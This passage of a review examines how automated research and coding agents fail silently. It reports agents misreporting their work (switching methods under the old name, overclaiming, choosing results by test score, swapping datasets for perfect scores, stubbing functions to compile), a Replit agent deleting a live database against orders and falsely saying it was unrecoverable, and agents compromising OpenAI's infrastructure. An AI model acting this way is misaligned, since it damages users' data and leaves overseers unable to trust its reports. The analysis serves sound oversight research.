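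Weak reasoning could explain the lower figure, but so could inherited errors. If a synthesis relies on two data analyses and one claim from the literature, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only about 60% of the time (0.855 × 0.855 × 0.821), so even an agent that combined them perfectly would often be wrong. The published rates can't separate these explanations. Either way, the interpretation, which is usually what readers want from a report, is the part most likely to be wrong.

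Checking statements also can't reveal what a report leaves out. Every sentence in a report on treatment response could be accurate even if the report omitted the two most useful datasets. Mitchener and colleagues' collaborators estimated that a long Kosmos run did work that would have taken them about six months. Such estimates don't reveal omissions either, because a reader can't notice that a dataset is missing without already knowing that it exists.

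## Case reports and audits of automated research

An agent's logs, code and notes may reveal a missing dataset that its finished report does not. Case reports and audits use these records to help show where silent failures begin. In case reports, developers describe what went wrong in projects carried out by their own systems. In audits, researchers inspect the work of systems that other people built, or give those systems tasks designed to expose failures. Kong, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Auto-Research*, a survey of the field, warn that later stages of a project can amplify early errors, and that research code can run without problems while implementing the wrong algorithm.

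### One project, stage by stage

Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet*, describe four attempts to take a machine-learning project from idea to paper with little human help. Six agents, all running Gemini 2.5 Pro, divided the work of proposing an idea, turning it into testable hypotheses, planning the experiments, evaluating the results, deciding what to revise and outlining the paper. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wrote and ran the experiments and drafted the text. The agents shared a folder of files, so each stage depended on what earlier stages had written down.

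One project concerned world models, which are learned simulators that let an agent practise without acting in its real environment. One such model, Dreamer, learns partly by reconstructing the images it receives, pixel by pixel. The idea agent proposed comparing image features extracted by a separate vision model, rather than pixels, so that the world model could learn mainly what matters in a scene.

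The question had a weakness that the agents could hardly have known about. When Trehan and Chopra consulted the researchers whose papers had inspired the question, one replied that they had tried the approach early on and that such methods can miss the fine detail needed for control. Researchers seldom publish failed attempts, so models have little chance to learn from them.

The next error was in the design. The plan was to train Dreamer on a fixed set of frames recorded while the system acted at random, but Dreamer has to keep collecting new experience as its behavior improves. The plan looked complete, and no agent noticed the mismatch until the experiment was over.

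Dreamer's original code used the TensorFlow library, but the coding agent rewrote it in PyTorch because the prompt mentioned modern practice. The rewrite introduced more errors, some of them obvious. For example, the program produced images 31 pixels wide, then 79, before the agent corrected the width to the required 64. Two other errors did not stop the program from running. The code used zeros in place of real rewards, so the part of the system that judges actions had nothing to learn from, while the other parts continued to train. A misplaced command also disconnected the new comparison, the project's one new idea, from the part of the model it was supposed to train, so the comparison had no effect on that part.

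The experiment still produced results, but the standard version of Dreamer, which was meant to be the baseline, performed 95% below published benchmarks. The coding agent went ahead with the comparison even though such a weak baseline made it meaningless.

The evaluation agent finally caught the problem, rating the experiment's faithfulness to the plan as low and concluding that the broken setup had hidden any effect. If it had missed this, the paper might have reported that the new method made no difference, and readers could not have known that the code had disconnected the method.

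This case suggests why silent errors get so far. Unlike an error that stops the program, a silent error doesn't have to be fixed before the agent can continue. It passes to the next stage, where the agent may have only a summary of how the results were produced.

### Drift, false success and other failures

Trehan and Chopra sort the problems in their four attempts into six types. In one of the most serious, which they call implementation drift, an agent that runs into difficulty replaces the planned method with an easier one.

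The clearest example comes from a project that was supposed to combine a world model with tree search, which plans by exploring many possible sequences of actions. Claude Code had written a planner that handled one situation at a time, but the training code gave it whole batches. After an hour, the training had completed less than 1% of its steps, and the cloud service's time limits kept interrupting it. Claude Code dropped the tree search instead of fixing this mismatch, and switched to actor-critic learning, a standard method. It said the change preserved the core idea and was far more efficient.

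The agent recorded the change in its log, but the project kept its old name, so someone who read only the results would have believed they came from tree search. The evaluation agent called the name a misnomer.

Drift also occurred in a project on cooperation in the card game Hanabi. The agent was told to fit a complex system into a single file, and twice it delivered a simplified version with a note calling it only a quick prototype. In each case, the agent seems to have prioritized getting code to work over building the system it was asked for.

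Another type, which Trehan and Chopra call overexcitement, is declaring success despite failed results. In a project on detecting jailbreaks, the agents didn't flag that some outputs were degenerate and some results were not statistically significant, and a person had to step in. The first draft of the paper then emphasised the positive findings and played down the limitations. In other drafts, Claude Code described its work as the first ever in a field, whatever the results.

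This happened partly because the evaluation agent relied on the coding agent's reports on its own experiments and did not examine the raw logs, so any optimism in those reports carried over into the evaluation. Trehan and Chopra also suspect that training models to please people makes them too positive, but they did not test this.

The other four types are easier to describe:

- **Bias toward training data.** In the Hanabi project, the agent kept installing an outdated software library that it presumably remembered from training. When it was told to use another library and an unrelated error occurred, it blamed the new library and switched back.
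- **Loss of memory and context.** The coding agent invented new settings for experiments when the plan had already specified them. While writing, it forgot to consult the earliest files, so the paper read like a list of experiments with no motivation.
- **Too little knowledge of the field.** In the Dreamer project, the agents chose a baseline that was unsuitable for the kind of control task they wanted to study.
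- **Weak scientific taste.** The tree-search project used a test so easy that the new method and the baseline both avoided every catastrophe. No difference between them could have appeared. The agents also ran it with only one random seed, so they could not tell an effect from chance.

These types overlap. The decision to continue with a baseline 95% below its normal performance could count as poor knowledge, poor taste or overexcitement.

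### The attempt that succeeded

Three of the four projects failed during implementation or evaluation. The fourth, on jailbreaks, led to a paper at Agents4Science 2025, a conference that required AI systems as first authors. The conference accepted 48 of 254 valid submissions. Three AI reviewers scored the paper 4, 6 and 4, and a human reviewer scored it 4, a borderline accept. The paper also passed the organisers' audit of its code.

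The project began with the idea that a jailbreak creates a conflict inside a model between following the request and refusing it. If so, the model's answers to the same prompt should vary widely in meaning. The agents tested a detector based on this variation. It failed, and one agent changed the research question to why. The final paper reports that the detector missed 85% to 98% of harmful prompts, mostly because well-trained models refuse in nearly the same words each time, and the detector classified prompts with consistent answers as safe.

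This was a better recovery than any in the shadow evaluations, where neither agent fundamentally changed direction after its ideas failed. But a question formed after a failed result needs new evidence, and the finished paper can look much the same if an agent instead builds a story around the results it already has. The project's files show that the agents wrote a new set of seven hypotheses after the first failure.

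Trehan and Chopra rate the experiments and writing as at least 95% the work of AI, but a small human contribution can decide the outcome. They chose this idea because it was easier to carry out than the others, and people found the degenerate outputs and toned down the claims.

One success in four attempts is compatible with a true success rate for such a pipeline anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Four attempts are also too few to show how common each failure is. A problem that affects one project in ten would not appear in four independent projects about 66% of the time (0.9^4 ≈ 0.66), so a type of failure missing from the list may still be common. Trehan and Chopra acknowledge that their observations can't provide rates. They also changed the pipeline between attempts, so they can't tell which change, if any, helped the last attempt.

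### What other developers report

*Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the developers' own paper on The AI Scientist, reports many of the same problems: undeveloped ideas, incorrect implementations of the main idea, errors in experiments, a lack of rigour, duplicated figures and inaccurate citations. Its main text does not give the frequency of each problem.

The AI Scientist's workshop success came from three papers that the team had selected by picking the most promising outputs at every stage, partly by checking that the code ran and correctly implemented the idea. People had therefore already screened out one of the most important silent failures. Even so, two of the papers fell below the acceptance threshold at a workshop that accepted 70% of submissions, and the team judged that none was good enough for the main conference.

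The AI Scientist also has its own AI reviewer. On conference papers from 2025, it matched human reviewers' balanced accuracy of 66%, but it accepted 52% of the papers that the conference had rejected. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment with two committees, one committee accepted only 17% of the papers that the other rejected. The AI reviewer's leniency makes it a poor choice for catching errors, even if its overall accuracy looks acceptable.

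Noticing an error does not help unless the information reaches an agent that acts on it. *Sibyl-AutoResearch* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in early runs of its research system, Sibyl. A reviewing agent might object that a claim lacked support, and the writing agent would polish the sentence without weakening the claim. A note might record the right lesson from a failed trial but never reach the planning agent. In one run, a draft scored highly for its writing although the project contained duplicate result files and lacked an essential control.

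The team responded by requiring Sibyl to turn these warnings into specific actions, such as a new test or a weaker claim. Looking back through their records, they found eight clear cases where a warning changed what Sibyl did later, usually in the next round of work. They did not compare Sibyl with other systems, and one cannot tell from the eight cases how many warnings had no effect.

### Crashes in the log, inventions in the paper

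In *MLReplicate*, Gaddipati, Muhammed and colleagues (2026) compared six research systems built by other groups. They reduced eight award-winning conference papers to short descriptions and had each system write its own paper on each topic. The 48 attempts produced 45 papers, eight of which were too short to review. An automated review process accepted 10 of the remaining 37, and human experts then reviewed those 10.

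The experts rated most of the papers between reject and borderline reject. They found invented or unsupported claims in 59% of cases. Gaddipati and colleagues describe this figure in different ways, but it must refer to individual reviews, since 59% of ten papers is not a whole number. One paper that the automated reviewers had accepted had blanks in place of the names of its datasets and measures, and described a component that did not exist in the code.

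CycleResearcher only writes text and runs no experiments, so any new experimental result in its papers had to be invented. Yet the human reviewers rated its papers slightly better than those of the other systems and flagged invented or unsupported claims in only 33% of cases, the lowest share among the four systems whose papers they saw. The comparison covers at most three CycleResearcher papers, so the ranking means little. Still, it shows that experts can miss the complete absence of experiments behind a fluently written paper, even when they know an AI wrote it and are looking for fabrication.

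Gaddipati and colleagues also analysed the runtime logs of one system, Tiny Scientist, which ran on the older model GPT-4o, and describe seven kinds of technical failure. The most damaging began with the planning agent, which might propose an image network for a dataset that contained only text reviews. In another case, the coding agent built a model that expected text, images and sound, although the data contained only text. It debugged the code repeatedly, but no change to the code could make the plan work. The coding agent could fix only one of the seven kinds, wrong or outdated arguments in calls to a software library.

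Tiny Scientist's experiments always ran on simple text tasks but failed when the plan mixed different types of data. Gaddipati and colleagues conclude that planning was a bigger obstacle than writing code, but they give no counts for the seven categories.

Error logs also record crashes, missing files and exhausted retries, but miss programs that run correctly and test the wrong thing. The tree-search project shows how one kind of failure can replace the other. Tiny Scientist's coding agent kept to an impossible plan and crashed, whereas Claude Code abandoned a difficult plan and produced a working program. A more capable and flexible coding agent might therefore crash less often but drift from the plan more often.

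### An audit with traps

Researchers have to put a system in the same situation many times to find out how often it makes a particular mistake. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) did this in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* with two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist. They looked for four bad practices: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data leak into training, reporting only flattering measures, and running many experiments but reporting only the one with the best test score.

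All the tests used an invented task, so the models could not have seen the answers in training. Each example was a row of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule determined whether to accept or reject it. A rule might require exactly three triangles and a red shape in fourth place.

**Easy benchmarks.** Luo and colleagues gave each system a list of 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, under meaningless names, and asked it to choose four. In one version, they also listed the best previous score on each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Agent Laboratory mostly ignored difficulty and took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of the runs where it made a choice. The AI Scientist chose evenly across difficulty levels when the list had no scores. When scores were included, the share of its choices from the easiest group rose from 18% to 47%.

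**Leaked test data.** The researchers reversed 20% or 30% of the test labels. Even a system that had found the true rule would then match only about 80% or 70% of the labels, so a much higher score would suggest that something was wrong. They ran each system 20 times and found no case of training on the test data.

They did find that Agent Laboratory replaced or cut down the dataset in two runs, and The AI Scientist did so in five. Three of those five runs reported 100% accuracy, and a fourth reported 97.5%. A reader who didn't know about the reversed labels would have taken the perfect scores for a great success. Agent Laboratory's papers did not mention the change to the dataset, and The AI Scientist's sometimes didn't either. In one case, the reason recorded in the logs was faster training. Changing the dataset resembles Trehan and Chopra's implementation drift, except that the system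 replaced the data and kept the method.

**Choice of accuracy measure.** In this test, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist could report either or both of two equally good measures of accuracy. One gave more weight to examples with many different shapes, and the other to examples with many different colours. The researchers then added errors that lowered one measure more than the other. They found no sign that either system deliberately picked the better-looking result, but the choices were arbitrary. When the instructions listed the shape measure first, Agent Laboratory reported only the shape measure in all 20 runs. When they listed the colour measure first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs. The AI Scientist used neither in 16 of its 40 runs and reported other measures instead.

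**Selection by test score.** Researchers are supposed to choose between methods on validation data and use the test data once, at the end. Choosing by test score lets luck inflate the result. If ten worthless methods each guess the answers to 100 yes-or-no test questions, each has an expected score of 50%, but the best of the ten will score about 58% on average. A paper that reports only the best score will make a worthless method look effective.

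To test whether the systems selected experiments by their test scores, Luo and colleagues collected sets of five finished experiments and ranked them by training and validation scores. They then swapped the test scores so that the top-ranked experiment had the worst test score and the bottom-ranked experiment had the best. A system that ignored test scores, as it should, would not change its selection.

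| Share of 200 trials | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, swapped | The AI Scientist, original scores | The AI Scientist, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the experiment with the best validation score | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Chose the one with the worst | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

Both systems changed their choices, and The AI Scientist changed them drastically. The right response to a conflict between validation and test results would be to investigate it, since choosing the method with the highest test score hides it. However, the swapped results were unnatural, and a person might also hesitate to report a method that did well in validation and badly on the test.

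The four results appear to have different causes. The systems seem to have followed the order of a list or the quickest route to a result more than any plan to deceive. The selection problem also comes partly from the scaffold, because the developers of both systems let the step that compares experiments see the test scores. Withholding those scores would prevent this mistake without changing the model.

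These figures are rates, which case reports can't provide, but they cover only two systems from 2025 on one artificial task. They don't show how often the same mistakes occur in ordinary projects.

### Finding the errors afterwards

Luo and colleagues also tested whether a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect the four problems as a reviewer when given instructions on what to look for. For each problem, they assembled 200 projects, half with the problem and half without. The model judged each project once from the paper alone and once from the paper, logs and code.

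| Problem | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Flattering measures | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Selection by test score | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Average | 51.4% | 74.0% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the paper alone was practically useless for this purpose. The logs list every experiment the system ran, but a paper that reports one good experiment looks the same whether the system ran one or fifty.

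The improvement may be smaller in practice. Leaked data and flattering measures were so rare that Luo and colleagues had to insert them into existing projects by hand and edit the logs to match. Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. They also told the reviewer which problem to look for, which a journal could not do. No people took part, so the result doesn't show how much human experts would gain from the logs.

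Even with the logs and code, the reviewer caught 78% of the flawed projects and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound ones. If one paper in ten had a given flaw, more than three-quarters of the papers it flagged would not have it. A journal could use such a tool to choose papers for closer review, but not to reject them.

### Newer agents and errors of interpretation

Most systems in these studies used models from 2024 and 2025. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, from October 2026, describes five projects by a much newer agent, GPT-6.1 Sol in OpenAI's Codex. The agent chose its own questions, and its developer reported every project in the series, so the results avoid the filtering that affects The AI Scientist's.

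In this study, a reviewing agent running Claude Opus 5.5 had access to all the records. It reran the analysis behind each first draft and got the same numbers every time. Its main objections were about what the numbers meant.

In one project, an agent tested whether numerical summaries of satellite images help to identify wetlands with similar patterns of flooding. As a planned check, it shuffled the summaries so that they no longer contained useful information. The shuffled summaries changed the result as much as the real ones did, which meant that the apparent benefit meant nothing. The agent had written a rule in advance for reporting such a case, but the abstract of its draft presented the benefit without applying the rule. In another project, the abstract led with the largest of four estimates and left out planned tests that had given different results.

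The agent fully or partly accepted all 40 of the reviewer's criticisms, and it rewrote the wetlands paper to say that it had not established any benefit. The reviewer had access to the records, and the reviewer's criticisms led to these corrections, but the reviewer did not check the final versions. A reviewer who had seen only the draft would probably have struggled to find the missing tests.

Other weaknesses came from the choice of question and were harder to repair. One paper's main result followed largely from mathematical properties of its data. Another tested a correction on data that needed little correcting, so a null result was almost certain. Before each project, a second model criticised the agent's five best questions. The criticism improved how the agent measured things but never changed which question it chose. In 19 of 20 reviews, the outside reviewers, Gemini 4 Argon and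 Muse Wonder, judged that the study's main answer was partly predictable from its design.

The agent's choice of question also depended heavily on incidental details of the instructions. During development, 7 of the 15 questions in one run concerned compression, storage, caching or duplicate data, topics that resembled the limits the instructions placed on the run. In the final series, four of the five projects used the same kind of satellite data because the agent was looking for recent technology with freely available results.

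Newer models may have largely overcome the coding failures in the earlier reports, leaving errors of judgment, but the agent also discarded questions that looked too hard to investigate. That would have reduced coding failures even if newer models were no better at coding. Five projects by one agent are too few to estimate failure rates, as are Trehan and Chopra's four.

### When the experiment is physical

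All of these projects ran on computers. The developers of The AI Scientist suggest that the same approach could extend to automated chemistry laboratories. In some existing systems, people still do the laboratory work. Luo and colleagues give the example of Robin, which proposes possible drugs and analyses the results of experiments that human researchers carry out.

Physical equipment would make some silent failures harder to find. Suppose an agent weighs samples on a scale that reads 2% too high. Its log would list the correct commands, its code would contain no mistake, and a reviewer who reran the analysis would get the same wrong answer. To catch the error, someone would have to weigh an object of known mass or use a second scale. The records that helped so much in the computer-based studies show the agent's commands and the equipment's readings, but not what happened to the sample.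 If the experiment used up the sample, nobody can measure it again.

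## Records from deployed systems

Systems in regular use give researchers a chance to see failures that are too rare to show up in a test or too damaging to cause on purpose. They also run in conditions that no test designer thought of. Galanti and colleagues ran their full system 150 times on a real arm. A failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs has an 86% chance of never appearing in a test of that size, but a robot that repeated a job 30,000 times would probably fail this way about 30 times.

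Records of deployed systems can easily mislead. Most come from companies that sell the system and decide what to count and publish, and projects that went badly are seldom written up. The records may also leave out human help. If an engineer resets a stuck robot and it finishes the job, the company may count a success. The success rate then measures the agent and its helpers together, so it means little without a count of how often people stepped in.

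### Humanoid robots at a BMW plant

In 2025, the robot maker Figure completed an 11-month pilot of its Figure 02 humanoid at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. According to Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW*, the robot took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and placed three of them on a welding fixture, each to within 5 millimetres. Ordinary industrial robots then welded them. Figure reports more than 1,250 hours of operation and more than 90,000 parts loaded. Assembly Magazine (2025) gives the same totals, which probably come from Figure, and adds that the pilot used two robots.

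Figure's goals were to complete a full cycle in 84 seconds, have all three parts in place in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and go a whole shift without anyone pausing or resetting the robot. Figure says it logged interventions, but its account gives no results for any of these goals.

The totals allow a rough check on speed. At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or one every 150 seconds over 1,250 hours. At the planned 84 seconds each, those cycles would have taken only 700 hours. Figure doesn't explain what it counts as operating time, so the robots may have worked more slowly than planned or spent much of the time waiting for the production line.

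Accuracy cannot be checked this way. At exactly 99% accuracy, the robots would have misloaded the fixture about 300 times during the pilot, or two to three times in a ten-hour shift. If a person had to correct each mistake, a robot could come very close to its accuracy goal and still miss its goal of zero interventions every day.

Figure gives more detail about hardware. The forearm failed most often because it fits three joints' worth of movement into a tight space that is hard to cool. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed the moving cables and the forearm circuit board that passed signals between the main computer and the wrist motors. Figure describes hardware failures as minimal but gives no count.

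The account mentions no failures of the software that controlled the robot, but some may have occurred. A part could end up 6 millimetres out of place because the software misjudged its position, the arm was out of calibration or a joint had worn. Without a log of the cause of each misplaced part, outsiders can't distinguish mechanical failures from software failures.

The pilot also tested endurance more than the ability to do long tasks. The robot repeated the same short job thousands of times, and the welding robots took the parts away after each cycle, so a mistake in one cycle had little chance of affecting the next. Wear and heat damage do carry over, however, and could make failures more likely over time. Simulated benchmarks leave this out because simulated robots don't wear out.

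A successful trial does not always lead to regular use. After a 2024 test at its Spartanburg plant, BMW Group said that no Figure robots remained there and that it had no definite timetable for bringing any in. After the 2025 pilot, Figure began retiring the Figure 02.

### Home robots with remote operators

A robot can also look more capable than it is when a person is controlling it remotely. In October 2025, 1X began taking orders for NEO, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal tried it before the launch and reported that a 1X employee with a virtual-reality headset had controlled it during every chore she saw, including loading a dishwasher. 1X was open about the remote control, saying that owners could schedule sessions in which an employee would guide the robot through chores it had not yet learned, and that these sessions would also provide training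 data.

Remote operation is a sensible backup, but it can hide how often the model fails. If a robot fails at one chore in five and a remote operator always finishes the job, a record of completed chores will show 100% success, even though the model completed only 80% of the chores on its own.

The same arrangement could help separate mechanical failures from model failures. When Google tested its newer orchestrator, it compared a person with a model as executor. A company with many home robots could make the same comparison on a much larger scale. Suppose a robot drops 2% of cups when a person controls it and 10% when the model does. The hardware is the same, so most of the model's drops probably come from its own decisions. The person and the model would have to be compared on the same chores, because operators are likely to get the hardest ones.

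### Translating Bun with one supervisor

Software projects usually leave better records than factories or homes, because version control stores every change. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one unusually large job. Bun, which Sumner created, is a popular program for running and packaging JavaScript code. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, and Sumner used a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for much of the work, so he is writing about his employer's product.

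Bun consisted of 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand. Memory management mistakes had caused many crashes and leaks. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes, so Sumner decided to translate the whole program into Rust. The translation took 11 days in May 2026. He used about 50 workflows, scripted loops that assign tasks to agents, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He puts the cost at about $165,000 and estimates that three engineers would have needed a year.

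The agents could use the old program to see exactly what the new one should do, an advantage that few large projects offer. Their checkers included the Rust compiler and at least two reviewing agents for each agent that wrote code. Each reviewer saw only the change, not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that the code was wrong. One reviewer noticed that a piece of code, which had compiled without errors, freed some memory while another part of the program was still using it.

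The third checker was Bun's test suite, which had about 60,000 tests and more than a million checks. The tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on both the Zig and the Rust versions. The agents first translated three files as a trial, then all 1,448. They worked through about 16,000 compiler errors, got the basic commands running and then turned to the failing tests. Within two days of the first run on the project's test servers, the number of test files with failures fell from 972 to 23.

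About two minutes into the full translation, agents that shared one copy of the code began running commands that set aside or erased one another's unsaved work. Sumner banned those commands. Later, when he asked for everything to compile, some agents replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins, which compiled but didn't do the functions' work. This was much like the implementation drift that Trehan and Chopra saw in research projects. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and he reports that the problem stopped within hours.

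In both cases, the agents recovered because a person noticed the pattern and changed the instructions. Sumner spent most of the 11 days watching the workflows and reading their output, so the project is not an example of agents working unattended.

### What the tests missed

Sumner merged the new version once every test passed on every platform and he had confirmed that the tests were really running. By July, he and his team had found and fixed 19 regressions, meaning features that worked in the old version but broke in the new one. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

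In one case, the Zig code contained a check that also added a file to a list. The equivalent Rust check runs only in the versions developers use for testing, so the version users received did not add the file, and automatic page reloading broke for some projects. In another case, an agent had left a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048. This cut the number of long filenames Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects exceeded the new limit.

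Nineteen regressions are few for half a million lines, but that count includes only those found by then. The release notes for *Bun v1.4.1* (September 2026) list at least five more in version 1.4.0, the first full release in Rust. One stopped a standard command from deleting folders. The notes don't attribute these regressions to the translation, and Bun reports that version 1.4 also fixed more than 2,900 issues, so other changes may have caused some of them.

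The Rust compiler's checks are also limited, because programmers can mark code as "unsafe" to lift some of the compiler's restrictions. Bun's *Rust codebase audit* (2026), which an AI system generated a week after the merge, counted 13,365 unsafe sites. Code outside those sites may have had problems too. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (2026), a brief second-hand summary, describes a bug report from May which found that a function marked as safe could leave the program pointing to memory it should no longer use. Sumner's team has since run 11 rounds of AI security review. It also runs automated tests that continuously feed unusual inputs to Bun's parsers. These tests had led to about 15 proposed fixes by July.

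In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks why anyone should trust a test suite to approve a million lines of new code when it had missed so many bugs in the old code. He is hardly neutral, but the 19 regressions support his objection, since they got past the same tests. However, the reviewing agents could also find errors by comparing the new code with the original. A team using agents to add new features would have no original to compare against.

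The two men also disagree about how the Zig version was tested. Sumner writes that his team was already testing it with unusual inputs around the clock, but Kelley writes that the team had told him it did no such testing. Neither account alone can settle the question.

Evidence from other users is more favourable. Simon Willison (2026), a software developer, found the names of 563 Rust source files inside his installed copy of Claude Code, which indicates that Anthropic ships the new version to its customers. Prisma, which makes database tools, reports that the new version behaved better than the old one in the conditions that matter for its service. It also says that the unsafe code still needs auditing and that people still need to review the translation.

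### Twice the output and less human review

The Bun project was a single job with an expert watching. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied everyday work at a software company, using data on 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, and merging it makes it part of the program. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company was labelling about 90% of pull requests as written by AI.

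| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

AI probably did not cause the whole increase. He and colleagues estimated a gain of 46% at April 2026 levels of AI use by comparing developers with their own earlier output and with co-workers in the same month. Two other methods put the average effect at 14% and 18%, and chance could explain either figure. The researchers think these two methods understate a gain that grows with use.

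The gain also depended on the age of the code. Starting to use AI was associated with 44% more pull requests in repositories created since 2022 and 12% more in older ones, an increase too small to distinguish from zero. This fits the idea that agents have more trouble with old, complicated programs, but the newer repositories also used more modern technology.

He and colleagues found no sign of a sudden fall in quality. Reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) made up a slightly smaller share of pull requests than before. They describe the merge rate as essentially flat, but the share of pull requests that developers did not merge rose from 9% to 15%.

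A flat revert rate is limited evidence that the share of bad changes held steady, because the rate also depends on how often someone notices and undoes them. If 4% of changes are bad and developers revert half of those, the revert rate is 2%. If 8% are bad and developers revert a quarter of those, the rate is still 2%, but three times as many bad changes remain in the program. People who never read a change may be slower to recognise it as the cause of a later problem. The fall in human review could therefore have had this effect, but the study doesn't show whether it did.

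Developers can also fix a faulty change without reverting it. The number of bug fixes per developer grew 2.6-fold as AI use rose, compared with 1.8-fold for all pull requests. Some of these fixes may have dealt with old bugs. When He and colleagues compared how often developers followed their AI-written changes with a bug fix and with a new feature in the same repository, they found no difference within 14 days. This comparison leaves out later fixes and fixes by other developers, and it doesn't show whether a fix touched the same files.

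The revert rate also does not show how much harm was done. The company's number of pull requests roughly tripled, so a constant revert rate would mean about three times as many reverts. The rate also counts a misspelled button and a payment failure equally, which is why Rabanser and colleagues report severity separately from frequency. Slow damage, such as the code erosion seen in SlopCodeBench, may never lead anyone to revert a particular change. As He and colleagues acknowledge, their measures miss defects, incidents and declining maintainability.

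*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied human review at 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and typically about 8 percentage points fewer of those with traces. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few very active people may account for it. Review was rarest for contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", presumably people who run many agents at once. Their review rate was only about 50% even before coding agents came into use, so agents can explain at most part of the difference from other contributors. The rate then fell below 30%, or to about 40% among repositories that were active throughout.

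### The Replit database deletion

Reverting a code change doesn't restore data that the code deleted. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an app with a coding agent from Replit. He reported on social media that the agent had deleted the app's live database, although he had told it to make no further changes without his permission. The database held records on about 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

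The agent then told Lemkin that he could not restore the data. He tried Replit's rollback feature anyway, and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode in which the agent could plan without changing anything.

In the recovery model, an agent repairs an error only if it notices the error and can reverse it. Here, a person decided to attempt the repair, which worked only because Replit had kept a copy that the agent had not destroyed. The agent's false statement about the rollback was a second failure. A user who believed it might have given up on the data, making the loss permanent, or spent weeks rebuilding it. Even with a working backup, an app with many active users could lose whatever they had entered since the last copy.

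When Lemkin asked for an explanation, the agent wrote that it had "panicked". A model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text, so it is poor evidence of what caused the deletion. The agent had permission to change live data, and the only safeguard was a written instruction. The damage therefore came partly from how Replit had built the system, and even a better model could sometimes do the same thing in that setup.

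This case shows that such a failure can happen, but not how often it does. Lemkin had a large audience and chose to post about it. Nobody outside Replit knows how many other projects its agents worked on that month without deleting anything, or how many smaller losses went unreported.

### Research agents inside OpenAI

Companies that use their own agents could supply the missing totals. In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that works under human direction on clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had judged this by its own metrics.

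OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide whether agents had succeeded at tasks its researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would need to do them. Success rates generally rose between January and July. But over the preceding six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

This limits how often the agents could have succeeded alone. Even if every task in that group had succeeded, fewer than half of the tasks would have succeeded without an intervention. If 70% of the group had succeeded, the share would be below 35%. The agents might also have finished some of the other tasks without help, since a researcher may step in to save time or because of a new idea. In the published figure, a one-line hint and a rescue both count as interventions. OpenAI concludes that agents still need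 significant human steering, especially on more complex tasks.

The classifier left out tasks with an uncertain outcome. This is reasonable for measuring success, but it probably removes many of the tasks where silent failures are hardest to detect. For example, an agent that draws the wrong conclusion from an experiment may not leave as clear a result as one that fixes a crashed training run. Researchers also chose which tasks to give to agents, and presumably favoured those they expected an agent to do well.

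People kept for themselves much of the work that agents had done badly in the shadow evaluations. OpenAI reports that its staff still set research priorities and judge which ideas and results to pursue, and that high-level planning makes up only a tiny share of what its agents write. The company's records therefore show little about how its agents would choose a direction or respond when an idea failed.

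The amount of agent work to supervise is also growing. By mid-August, agents in OpenAI's research organisation were running for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of human labour. If people have less time to check each task, they may intervene less often even though the agents need just as much help.

The same announcement describes a failure that neither the success rate nor the intervention rate would capture, because it would count as at most a few failed tasks. On 20 July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service it used to run training, then restored it with tighter restrictions. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release.
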